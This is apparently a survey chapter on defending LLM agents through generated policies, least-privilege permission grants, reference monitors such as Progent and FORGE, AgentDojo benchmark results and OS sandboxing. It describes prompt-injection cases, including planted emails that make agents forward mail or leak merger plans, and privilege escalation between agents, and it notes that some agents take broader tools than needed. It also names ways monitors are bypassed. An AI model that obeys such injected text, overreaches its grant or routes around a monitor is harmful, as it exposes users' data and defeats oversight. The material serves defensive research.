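Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) present in *Contextual Agent Security*, uses a model to write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and any context the developer trusts. It never receives the text of emails, the contents of files or the output of tools, so instructions hidden in them cannot alter the rules. For each function, the model returns whether the function may run, a pattern that its arguments must match and a reason in plain English. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy and sends the reason for any refusal back to the agent, which can try something else.

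In one example, Alice asks her agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The generated policy lets the agent send mail from Alice to addresses at work.com if the subject contains the word "urgent", and it forbids deleting mail. These rules are too strict because they would block a reply with the subject "Server down", even if the matter were urgent. They are also too loose because the address pattern, as printed, would accept a longer outside address that contains "@work.com". Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a simpler language, with comparisons such as "starts with" or "ends with", would avoid the complexity of patterns.

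The Conseca prototype ran on 20 tasks involving files and email, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, with results averaged over five trials. The agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a handwritten policy that allowed everything except deletion. It completed none with a handwritten policy that refused every change, because every task required some change. Conseca therefore reduced the number of completed tasks about as much as the permissive handwritten policy did.

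The security test of Conseca used a planted email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, which told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A single planted email is weak evidence, but the exception shows a limit of the method. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in her manager's email, the rule writer cannot determine which actions to allow without reading the email.

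Developers also have to be careful about what they trust. The prototype trusts file and folder names, which is reasonable on Alice's own machine but riskier in a repository copied from the internet, where strangers chose the names. Another weakness is that Conseca checks actions one at a time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a series of individually allowed actions can still cause harm together.

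### A planned sequence that can change

In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a model plan the whole task before the agent reads anything from outside. The model uses the user's request to produce a minimal sequence of function calls and a checklist of arguments for each call, including which values must come from earlier results. For the documentation agent, the sequence might be to list the folder, read the source files, fetch the manual and write the README. The checklist catches attacks that use an expected function with different arguments. For example, if a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, injected text cannot change the booking to one from London to New York.

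A plan can't cover every call an agent will need, so DRIFT lets the agent make unplanned calls that only read data. If an unplanned call would change data or affect an outside party, a second model judges whether it serves the original request. If the model approves the call, DRIFT adds it to the plan. If the model doesn't approve the call, DRIFT asks the user, which the tests counted as a refusal. Before tool results enter the agent's memory, another component removes any instructions in them that conflict with the user's request.

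Li and colleagues tested DRIFT on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. They added the components one by one to an agent running GPT-4o-mini:

| Protection | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
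| Plan that can change | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan that can change, with conflicting instructions removed | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. It did particularly badly on tasks that needed three or more calls. Letting the plan change restored most of the lost completions but more than doubled the share of successful attacks, because an attacker can exploit that flexibility. Removing hostile instructions brought that share back down. Progent, another system that revises its rules during a task, let 9.4 per cent of attacks through.

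Attacks designed to fool the component that removes instructions raised DRIFT's figure only to about 2 per cent. The results were much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, where every defence tested either let many attacks through or blocked too much useful work. All these tests used models from 2024, so the completion rates in particular may be out of date.

Approving every read automatically is also risky, because a page fetch looks like a read but can send data out. *Sapien* (2026), which also uses a model to generate rules, reports that permissive read access accounted for 16.1 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks it failed to prevent. One of the attackers' goals was just to get the agent to visit a chosen web address.

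### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the agent's plan as given and calculates which permissions it needs. It works with OAuth, a protocol that lets a program use part of someone's account without having the password. A service divides access into scopes, each of which authorises a set of functions. MiniScope calculates the permissions from the agent's planned calls and a table of which scopes authorise which functions, compiled from the service's public documentation.

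Several scopes will often authorise the same call, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 functions. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an optimisation problem. For each scope v, let x(v) be 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 if it doesn't:

> minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)
>
> so that, for every planned call, Σ x(v) ≥ 1 over the scopes that authorise it

MiniScope's solver weights each scope by the number of functions it authorises and searches for the narrowest combination that covers every planned call. If the user has already granted some scopes, the solver keeps them and adds as little as possible. MiniScope then prompts the user to approve the additions and blocks any call outside the approved scopes.

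In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which now needs full access to the mailbox instead of read-only access. The user sees the request for full access and can refuse it. But if she had granted full access earlier, MiniScope would have allowed the deletion without prompting her.

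Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope's solver on model-generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared it with language models that were given the same plan and told to choose the least privilege. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the optimal set of permissions in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and two open models did so in 20 to 34 per cent. The solver added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. In tasks across several services, using a model instead cost about $0.063 per request. The solver also identified six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The researchers did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops.

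A harder problem is that a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8 to 33.3 per cent of tasks had at least two sufficient sets of permissions, neither of which contained the other or could be made smaller. The figure for Google was 3.2 per cent. Xu built the tasks from the tables, so the rates in everyday use may differ.

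One of the Google tasks is to read a project's details in BigQuery, a database service. Either of two scopes is enough:

| Scope | Functions authorised | Functions that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| Read-only access to the whole cloud platform | 565 | 61 | 27 |

MiniScope would select the first option because it authorises fewer functions. A user who mainly fears damage to her data might prefer the second. Xu recommends showing such alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

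Models don't choose well among these alternatives by themselves. Xu had six frontier models make 1,708 choices from lists of sufficient grants, and 99.0 per cent of their picks were minimal. That is better than the models in the MiniScope study did, but those models had to build the set themselves. In 22.1 per cent of Xu's cases, though, another grant on the list was at least as good on all four risk measures and better on at least one: the number of functions, the number that change something, the services reached and access to administrative functions.

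### Choosing the plan before the permissions

As with the documentation agent that could send code to an online summarising service, even the smallest permissions for a plan are excessive if the plan is needlessly intrusive. Wei and Xiong therefore apply least privilege to the plan and not to each call. Zhou and Zhang turn this into a condition. Let g be the user's goal, q the quality she requires and Π_q(g) the set of plans that reach the goal at that quality. A(π) is the authority that plan π needs, and G is the authority in the grant. The agent should choose

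> π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

In other words, it should look among the plans that are good enough for one that needs nothing beyond the grant.

Their example is an assistant that has to write a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It can process the records locally, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Suppose the grant and the two plans compare as follows:

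| Authority | In the grant? | Local plan | Hosted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Read the broader dataset | No | Not needed | Needed |
| Disclose data to the analysis service | No | Not needed | Needed |
| Send the report to the named recipient | Yes | Needed | Needed |

If the local and hosted plans would both produce a good enough report, the agent should process the records locally. MiniScope, given only the hosted plan, would calculate the smallest set of permissions that plan needs and ask the user to approve them, so she wouldn't learn that the job could be done without disclosing the records.

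If the local analysis is too poor, no plan meets the condition. The assistant can then ask for a specific extension of the grant, offer a less ambitious report or ask the user what she wants. The required quality therefore affects security, because a user who insists on a slightly better report may rule out the only plan that keeps her data local. Some plans also can't be clearly ranked, for example when one needs access to sensitive local files and another sends less sensitive data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang would present such plans with their trade-offs, since the right choice depends on the user's policy.

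The condition is hard to apply because the agent may need to explore before it knows what a plan requires. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and choosing the plan afterwards. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) instead sets a ceiling for the whole task at the start of a coding task. Its software derives the ceiling by checking a predicted grant before any repository text or tool output is available. Any authority the agent delegates to a sub-agent must come from within that ceiling.

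Agents don't reliably choose the less intrusive option unprompted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents used a more privileged tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases. The paper proposes that agents consider the privilege each option needs as part of their planning.

### How often models mistranslate rules

When a model writes the rules, it can misunderstand the user even if nobody is attacking. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy had a model translate 372 English access rules into Rego. With a single prompt, only 15.3 per cent of the translations were correct. This rose to 50.3 per cent with a staged process that extracted the parts of each rule, checked them against the organisation's list of valid terms, and then generated and tested the code. A translation counted as correct only if it compiled, met a style checker's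 standards, and passed tests of requests it should allow and refuse, so some of the failures may have been matters of style.

They worried most about errors that a compiler cannot detect. The model might drop a condition such as "for their team", turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, or leave out the default refusal. It also often failed to write a rule actively denying something the text prohibited. With the single prompt it got only 37.5 per cent of prohibitions right, against 87.5 per cent with the staged process. Default deny makes a missing prohibition less dangerous, but the action will still go through if another rule allows it.

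Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) report much better results in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. Their model fills in a fixed template with who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. Ordinary software then converts the template into a policy. Across 714 sentences, 95.7 per cent of the outputs had the same meaning as the original sentence.

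They also have the system translate each rule back into English and ask a model whether the original sentence states it. This check sent 10.5 per cent of the sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 that contained errors. In earlier work, checks on structure alone caught only 9.2 per cent of the errors that the researchers had planted, because a rule that allows access to a patient's whole record is as well formed as one that allows access only to her identification number.

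The two studies measured different things, so the gap between 50.3 and 95.7 per cent doesn't show how much better the template is. Both also used sentences that already stated rules. A request to document a repository contains no rule about passwords or websites, so a model has to infer what the developer would want.

Rules that are too strict are safer than rules that are too loose, but they can block actions the agent needs for its task. *ActGov* (2026) refines its rules on sample tasks and attacks. When its developers tried the rules on a different kind of task, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed far less of its legitimate work.

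### When hostile text reaches the rule writer

Keeping outside text away from the rule writer works only if the user's request contains none. People paste web pages and emails into their requests, and Conseca treats the whole request as trusted. In the Anthropic exercise, a colleague submitted an attacker's setup instructions, which included an order to send out the colleague's credentials. Conseca's rule writer would have received that order as part of a trusted request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt can lead a system to derive broader permissions than the user intended.

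Other requests require the agent to act on instructions that someone else wrote. *Sapien* tested its generated rules against 212 attacks that needed only tools the user's task already required. The rules blocked 64.6 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for generated lists of allowed tools. *Sapien* attributes 16 per cent of the remaining attacks to imprecise rules. The rest included cases where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a notice, so the rule writer had to consult text that the attacker controlled. The results are deliberately pessimistic because the evaluation assumed that an attacker could subvert any model that read such text.

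Coding agents also read standing instructions from files in the repository, and an attacker can use those files to request unnecessary permissions. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether each permission is needed. Their system uses a model to translate the instructions into a list of permissions. It then removes one permission at a time and reruns the task in a sandbox that enforces the reduced list. If the result still passes its tests, the system marks the removed permission as unnecessary for that task and flags the file as suspicious. A permission needed only in rare cases would also look unnecessary, unless the tests included one of those cases.

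## Reference monitors that check each action

A policy has no effect until software applies it to the agent's actions. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, a panel led by James P. Anderson set out the requirements for such software and called it a "reference monitor", which became the standard term. The monitor must check every access and resist alteration. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because one error in the checking code can undo every rule in the policy.

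These requirements are easy to break by accident. If a monitor checks the documentation agent's file-reading tool, but the agent also has a search tool that prints the contents of matching files, the agent can use the search tool to read files the monitor would have blocked. If the policy sits in a folder the agent can write to, the agent can change its own rules. A monitor that depends on a large agent framework and dozens of libraries is too big for anyone to check line by line.

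### Keeping the model out of the trusted computing base

The trusted computing base of such a monitor contains the code that intercepts calls, the code that works out which file a path leads to, the policy, the program that evaluates it and the operating system underneath. "Trusted" means only that the protection depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. Everything else can misbehave without breaking the protection.

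The language model has to be outside the trusted computing base because prompt injection can steer it, its output can differ from one run to the next, and nobody can read its parameters to confirm that it will obey a rule. Palumbo and colleagues therefore treat the model as a component that may attempt anything, and their monitor doesn't need information about why the model made a request.

They also tested what happens when the model is the only protection. An agent running GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise an outside document and email the summary, and its prompt told it not to disclose confidential files. The document contained a demand disguised as a compliance audit, and the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the monitor in place it never did, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time. In an internal Microsoft test of 45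 hostile and 15 ordinary prompts, the violation rate was 26.67 per cent when the safety rules existed only in the prompt. Both tests are small, but their failure rates are far too high for a security boundary.

A model can still help write rules, as long as ordinary software limits the damage from its mistakes. SkillGuard's inspection of commands does not meet that condition.

### One call allowed and one refused

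A monitor intercepts each call before it has any effect, resolves the names in it to actual objects, evaluates the rules and returns a verdict to allow, deny or ask. It records the outcome and, if the call goes ahead, checks that the object the tool uses is the one it approved. Here are two calls from the documentation agent, which may read any file in the repository's folder:

| Step | Reading the source code | Reading the setup notes |
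|---|---|---|
| Intercept the call | `read_file("/repo/src/parser.py")` | `read_file("/repo/docs/setup.md")` |
| Resolve the name | An ordinary file in the repository | A link to the developer's private key, outside the repository |
| Evaluate the rules | The rule for reading the repository applies | No rule applies |
| Give the verdict | Allow | Deny, by default |
| Record | The call, the file and the verdict | The call, the file and the verdict |
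| Check the object used | The tool opens the file that the monitor resolved | The tool opens nothing |

Both paths begin with the repository's folder, so a monitor that only compared text would have allowed both calls.

The check on use matters because another program could replace the source file with a link between the verdict and the action, and the approved name would then lead somewhere else. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that resolves the object before deciding and checks again when the operation reaches it. The monitor could also close the gap by opening the file itself, checking what it has opened and passing the open file to the tool. As with the tickets Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler, the tool then receives the object along with the authority to use it.

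When the agent tries to write to the README, the monitor asks the developer for a decision and holds the call until they answer. The record also provides the history needed to apply the rule on the agent's page requests.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, a paper from 2000, Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program run and stop it. The answer is that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the following kind:

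If a run breaks the rule, it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

"The agent never sends mail outside the company" is a safety property. A violation happens at a definite step, when the agent sends the first such message, and the monitor can block that step.

"The agent eventually deletes its temporary copies" is not a safety property, because no single step violates it and the agent might always delete them later. Adding a deadline makes it one, because the violation then occurs when the deadline passes, although the monitor may still need another program to do the deleting. Likewise, no monitor of this kind can ensure that the agent eventually finishes the README, and one that refuses every call violates no safety property. Tests of monitors therefore have to count completed tasks as well as stopped attacks.

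Schneider's result also implies that a monitor cannot enforce rules that compare one run with another. For example, the rule "the page requests reveal nothing about the passwords" means that the agent would have sent the same requests if the passwords had been different. A monitor cannot check this because it observes only the current run. It can instead enforce a stricter safety property, such as banning page requests after the agent has read the password file. This blocks some harmless requests too, although labels on data can make the stricter rule more precise.

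### Checking the name and arguments of a call

Developers can place a monitor at several points between the model and the world. The most common is the tool call, which has a name and structured arguments that software can check exactly. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the monitor there. Two rules for the documentation agent would look roughly like this in their notation:

```
allow  read_file  when { path match "^/repo/" }
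forbid write_file when { path == "/repo/README.md" },
       fallback request user inspection
```

For each call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, testing those that forbid before those that allow. The first rule whose conditions are met decides the outcome, and if there is none, Progent blocks the call. A rule that forbids can specify whether Progent then stops the agent, refers the call to the user, or returns a message explaining the refusal so that the agent can try something else. The second rule above produces an "ask" by forbidding the call and referring it to the user.

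A model writes the task's rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user tells the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must summarise recent mail and post the summary on Slack, so the rules then have to allow those actions. But one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might propose a rule allowing that too.

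Progent handles this by comparing the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

> A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that it allows nothing the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6 per cent of the updates did. A model that falls for the planted email can therefore propose a wider policy but can't put it into effect unless the approver, human or automatic, accepts it.

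Progent does not stop attacks that use only allowed calls, such as a web page that persuades the agent to book one legitimate hotel over another. The tools it covers depend on how a developer installs it. As a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, it requires no changes to the agent but misses tools built into the agent. It can cover those as well if it is installed as a library inside the agent.

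Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released as a public preview by April 2026, is a similar gateway. It sits between an MCP client and its servers and evaluates rules written in Rego, Cedar or YAML before each call. It also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model receives them and inspects what the tools return. Each entry in its log depends on the one before, so altering an old entry leaves a trace. In Microsoft's own measurements, evaluating a typical set of rules took less than a millisecond.

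The toolkit checks each call separately and does not yet connect calls that are harmless alone but harmful together, such as reading a settings file and then fetching a page.

### Remembering what came before

Palumbo and colleagues built their Datalog rules into a monitor called FORGE, which keeps a graph of every message, tool call and tool result in a task. An arrow from one to another means that the first may have influenced the second. The rules follow these arrows back from an action to whatever may have influenced it.

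FORGE can't detect which parts of a conversation a model used, so it treats each response as depending on every earlier message the model received. The extra dependencies may cause it to block something harmless, but missing a real one could let a leak through. When the agent attempts an action, FORGE waits until its dependency graph contains every event the action depends on. It then adds the action's arguments and the verified identity of whoever is acting, and evaluates the policy. If one rule allows the action and another denies it, the action is denied.

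This makes it possible to write rules about the order of actions. In one case study, FORGE stopped a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor from publishing its changes until security scans had covered every recent edit. In another, agents researching drug side effects needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without the monitor and none with it. They reached the same correct answers in both cases, but the average time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with the monitor.

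Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee that a denied action never runs also depends on FORGE intercepting every relevant action. FORGE attaches to the functions that several popular agent frameworks use to run tools, and to two widely used Python libraries for web requests. Code that opens a network connection another way bypasses it. The graph can also be incomplete if one function starts several tasks at once and FORGE does not capture the messages they produce.

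SEAgent applies the idea to systems in which agents pass work to each other. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home with a web-search agent from an unverified supplier and a trusted agent that controls the door lock. The search agent has no access to the lock, so it asks the lock agent to open the door, and the lock agent complies, which makes it another case of Hardy's confused deputy. A monitor that checked only the final call would miss the escalation, because that call is a trusted agent using its own tool.

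SEAgent records the path from agent to agent to tool, such as from a search agent through a lock agent to a lock. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is private or unchecked. Agents and databases have simpler labels. One policy blocks any path that starts at an unverified agent and ends at a tool with a sensitivity label above low, no matter how many agents are in between. Because the policies refer to labels, a new tool needs new labels but usually no new policy.

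SEAgent's weakness is that it allows any call that matches no policy, which is the opposite of default deny. It allows even a known harmful pattern if a tool has the wrong label. In the tests, a model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

A monitor that tracks past actions also needs a rule for when to clear its record. If SEAgent kept its graph between requests, an earlier web search would make a later, unrelated request look suspicious. Clearing the graph but keeping the agent's memory would create a different problem, because an instruction planted during one request could take effect in a later one with no visible source. Ji and colleagues therefore clear both after each request. A separate model then selects the earlier entries relevant to the new request, and SEAgent restores them to the graph with their origins.

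The written instructions for an agent's skills already contain some of the rules worth enforcing. *VIGIL* (2026) turns these rules, along with an operator's own constraints, into policies about the order of events, the arguments of calls and the movement of values between calls. In runs on office, operational and engineering tasks, it detected more than 95 per cent of violations, with a false-positive rate below 10 per cent. That is useful for finding faults, but a security boundary that misses up to one violation in twenty could let through an attacker who can retry.

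### Checking resources and browser requests

A developer who writes rules about a tool's arguments has to write one for every tool that reaches the same data. If the documentation agent can read files through two tools, the developer needs two rules and may forget one. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead. It represents a calendar, for example, as a tree of years, months and days, and a permission combines a part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026.

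When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts those the user has granted:

> remaining = needed − granted
>
> allow the call only if nothing remains

If a call reads events from 1 January to 15 February and the user has granted access only to January, AC4A refuses the call because the February dates aren't covered. The user can see from the uncovered dates exactly which permission is missing.

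For agents that use a browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent has no permission to see or click. Sharma and Grossman tried both versions of AC4A with GPT-5.4-mini on a flight booking. With permission to read the June calendar, the agent could see when the user was free that month but could not see July or add an event in June. It could search for flights, but it needed the user's permission to book a particular flight and a further permission to use the user's credit card. These scripted scenarios show that the checks work, but they don't measure how many attacks AC4A would stop or how often it would interfere with legitimate tasks.

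AC4A depends on the application's function being correct. If the function lists only January for a call that also reads part of February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit and cannot detect the error. On web pages, unmapped elements stay visible, and a site redesign can break the mapping. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these mappings the biggest practical obstacle. Permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent with permission to move one appointment could later delete another on the same day.

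*ceLLMate* (2025) checks the actions of browser agents by intercepting their web requests. These agents click and type, usually while the user is logged in to her accounts. The screen position of a click reveals little about what the click does, but the web request it triggers contains an address and the data that the browser is about to send. ceLLMate uses an "agent sitemap" to match these requests to meaningful actions, such as making a purchase. The monitor doesn't depend on how the agent works internally, and tests of a Chrome-based version found negligible delay.

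| Position of the monitor | What it can check | What it can miss | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments | What the tool does once it starts, and links between calls | Progent, Microsoft's gateway |
| Call history | The order of events and what may have influenced a call | Events that nobody recorded | FORGE, SEAgent, VIGIL |
| Application resource | The particular days, flights or files that a call needs | Access that the application's mapping leaves out | AC4A |
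| Browser request | The address and data of each web request | Actions outside the browser, and requests that the sitemap misdescribes | ceLLMate |

A developer can combine these positions. A browser monitor would add little for the documentation agent, which works mostly with files. But a monitor that remembers earlier calls would catch the leak through a page request, which a simple check of each call would miss.

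### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Li and colleagues tested DRIFT, has become the usual way to compare such systems. Each attack case pairs a normal task with an attacker's goal. For instance, while an agent is going through a user's messages, a tool might return one that contains an instruction to transfer money. The benchmark scores the user's task and the attacker's goal separately, so an agent can succeed at both. It also runs the tasks without attacks, to measure how much a defence hinders ordinary use.

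Three of the monitors have results on AgentDojo. The tests of Progent and FORGE both used GPT-4o, and each pair of figures shows the agent without and with the monitor:

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | Little change | Not reported |
| FORGE | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 72.5% → 63.8% | 5.93 → 7.70 seconds per run |
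| SEAgent | 39.1% → 0% | Measured elsewhere | Measured elsewhere | 3 to 6 milliseconds per check, measured elsewhere |

The starting points differ because the researchers set up their agents differently. In the FORGE tests, for example, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself cut successful attacks from 25.2 to 14.1 per cent. The change within each row is therefore more informative than a comparison between rows.

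FORGE showed the clearest loss of usefulness. With no attack under way, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks because the policy blocked some calls that the user's task needed. Palumbo and colleagues also ran a stricter policy on the same monitor, which blocks consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. This policy let through 0.6 per cent of attacks, hardly fewer than before, but the agent completed only 33.2 per cent of its tasks. Most of the lost usefulness therefore came from the choice of policy, not the monitor.

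That result also affects how to interpret SEAgent's perfect score. One of SEAgent's main policies is similar to the strict one because it refuses sensitive actions that follow unchecked outside content. Ji and colleagues measured task completion on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent did about as well as an unprotected agent. It blocked only two harmless tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Many AgentDojo tasks require the agent to act on something it has just read, and SEAgent would probably fail more of those.

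Shi and colleagues report that Progent caused almost no loss of usefulness in their main test, where all expansions of the rules were approved automatically. The model's initial rules, without updates, reduced the rate of successful attacks to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Attacks written to manipulate the rule updates raised the rate only slightly. However, Li and colleagues measured a rate of 9.4 per cent for Progent in their own comparison, so the result seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

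Scoring accounts for some of the remaining differences. AgentDojo counts certain attacks as successful when the agent attempts the harmful call, even if a monitor blocks it. Shi and colleagues corrected one such attack task by hand and left out two others, in which false information steers the agent to a different hotel. Palumbo and colleagues reported results both with and without blocked calls counted as successes. Excluding blocked calls lowers FORGE's attack success rate from 0.9 to 0.2 per cent. The remaining successful attacks target the text of the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check.

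The delay comes mostly from the agent having to query the model again and find another way after a refusal, rather than from the checks. Deciding whether to allow an action took a median of 0.19 milliseconds in a separate test with 32 agents running at once. FORGE's average run took 30 per cent longer, but the median run took about 6 per cent longer, which suggests that a minority of runs slowed down a lot.

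GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist these attacks better even without protection. The attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 6.8 per cent of cases without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. Palumbo and colleagues tested more recent models on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent must follow a company's rules on matters such as refunds and bookings. They translated those rules into Datalog for the monitor to enforce. With the monitor, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent in the airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 gaining the most and Gemini 3.1 Pro losing slightly, and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent in the retail tasks. Success rose because breaking a rule would have failed the task anyway, and the refusal showed the agent what to correct.

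### When a rule loses its meaning

A monitor can apply its rules perfectly and still permit something the user forbade if some of the user's restrictions were lost before the rules reached it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send a summary to Alice. The policy records both the content and the recipient, but the system then issues the agent a credential that only grants permission to send mail. The mail service would accept this credential for a message to Bob, or for one with the full records attached, even though no component has malfunctioned.

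Zhou and Zhang express what should hold as a condition:

> α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is every effect those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's own terms. For example, it might translate a raw network request into "a message containing S goes to Alice". ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. Whatever the controls allow must be something the user approved.

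In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains one effect, sending S to Alice. The credential allows mail with any content to any recipient, so the condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. Controls that block some permitted actions still satisfy the condition, although they prevent some useful work. To satisfy it in the example, the system could put the recipient and content into the credential, provided that the mail service checks them, or a monitor could check them before the request reaches the service.

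Software can test the condition automatically if three assumptions hold. The policy and the descriptions of effects must be in a language, such as Datalog, in which software can always answer such questions. The translation α must include every effect a call might have, even unlikely ones. The agent must also be unable to reach the outside world without going through the controls.

The hardest part of checking a call is knowing what effects it might have. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool operation should come with an effect contract, which lists the resources it may access, the data it may send, who receives that data and what it may change. For example, the online summarising service that the documentation agent could use looks harmless from its name and its single argument, a piece of text. Its contract would list an outside company as the recipient of that text, and a monitor could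 then detect that the call discloses source code the developer never agreed to share.

A contract that omits an effect lets unauthorised actions through, and one that lists effects the tool can't produce blocks legitimate work. Contracts also go out of date when a tool's behaviour changes. Zhou and Zhang propose building contracts from code analysis, sandboxed trial runs, records of past behaviour and the developer's own description, and marking any effects that are uncertain. AC4A's mappings partly serve as contracts, but they cover only the resources a call needs, and AC4A assumes they are correct.

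Effect contracts are still a proposal, and they may never be complete for a service whose code nobody outside the company can inspect. When a tool runs on the developer's own machine, the operating system still limits what its process can do, even if the tool's contract is wrong.

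## Isolating the processes and machines in which agents run

Checks on tool calls work when each call does one known thing, but a single shell command can do anything the operating system allows. Suppose the developer also wants the documentation agent to test the examples in the README. The agent calls its shell tool with `pytest`, a common command that runs a Python project's tests. The monitor receives one short, harmless-looking call, but the tests are programs, and any of them could read private keys, delete folders or open network connections. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can use whatever files, credentials and network its environment makes available.

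Limits have to apply to the running program, whatever command started it. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that hostile code can get around a rule against a program's name by renaming the program or reimplementing it. Inspecting the command's text more closely doesn't solve this.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, can apply such limits because it controls files, memory, devices and network connections. A program has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call, to use any of them. A sandbox either restricts those requests or gives the program a different kernel to talk to. The main options, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

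| Isolation | What the code shares with the host machine | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, and any files the rules don't block | Whatever the rules missed, or the whole machine if the flaw is in the kernel |
| Container | The kernel, and any folders the user mounts | The machine and every other container on it |
| Container with gVisor | A short list of host system calls, and mounted folders | gVisor's own restricted process; going further takes a second flaw, in the host kernel |
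| Virtual machine | The hardware, the software that runs the virtual machine, and mounted folders | Only the virtual machine if the flaw is in its own kernel, but possibly the host if it is in the software that runs it |

In every row, the code can still misuse whatever the user deliberately gave it, such as a writable project folder.

### Restricting a process on the same machine

Linux can restrict a process in several ways. Namespaces give it a separate view of part of the system, such as its own set of files or network devices. Seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Landlock limits which folders a process can read or write and which network ports it can connect to. It doesn't require administrator rights. Bubblewrap is a small tool that sets up namespaces and starts a command inside them. On macOS, the equivalent is Seatbelt, which enforces a written profile of permitted actions. Any program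 the sandboxed command starts inherits the same limits, so the tests that `pytest` runs can't escape them by launching another program.

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock combines the Linux mechanisms Landlock and seccomp. Landlock enforces rules fixed in advance, such as which folders are readable, and seccomp blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. When a decision depends on details of the call, such as which host the program is trying to contact, the kernel pauses the program and passes the call to a supervisor process outside the sandbox.

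The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to open the connection itself, so that the program can't change the address after the check. If Sandlock can't decide safely, it refuses the call.

Sandlock can also hold a command's file changes until the user keeps or discards them. It can split a job into stages with different limits, so that one stage can read private data without network access and the next can use the network but receives only what the first passes on. A hijacked first stage could still pass on a secret, because Sandlock doesn't check what passes between stages. Sandlock followed its policy in all ten small tests of file, network and memory limits.

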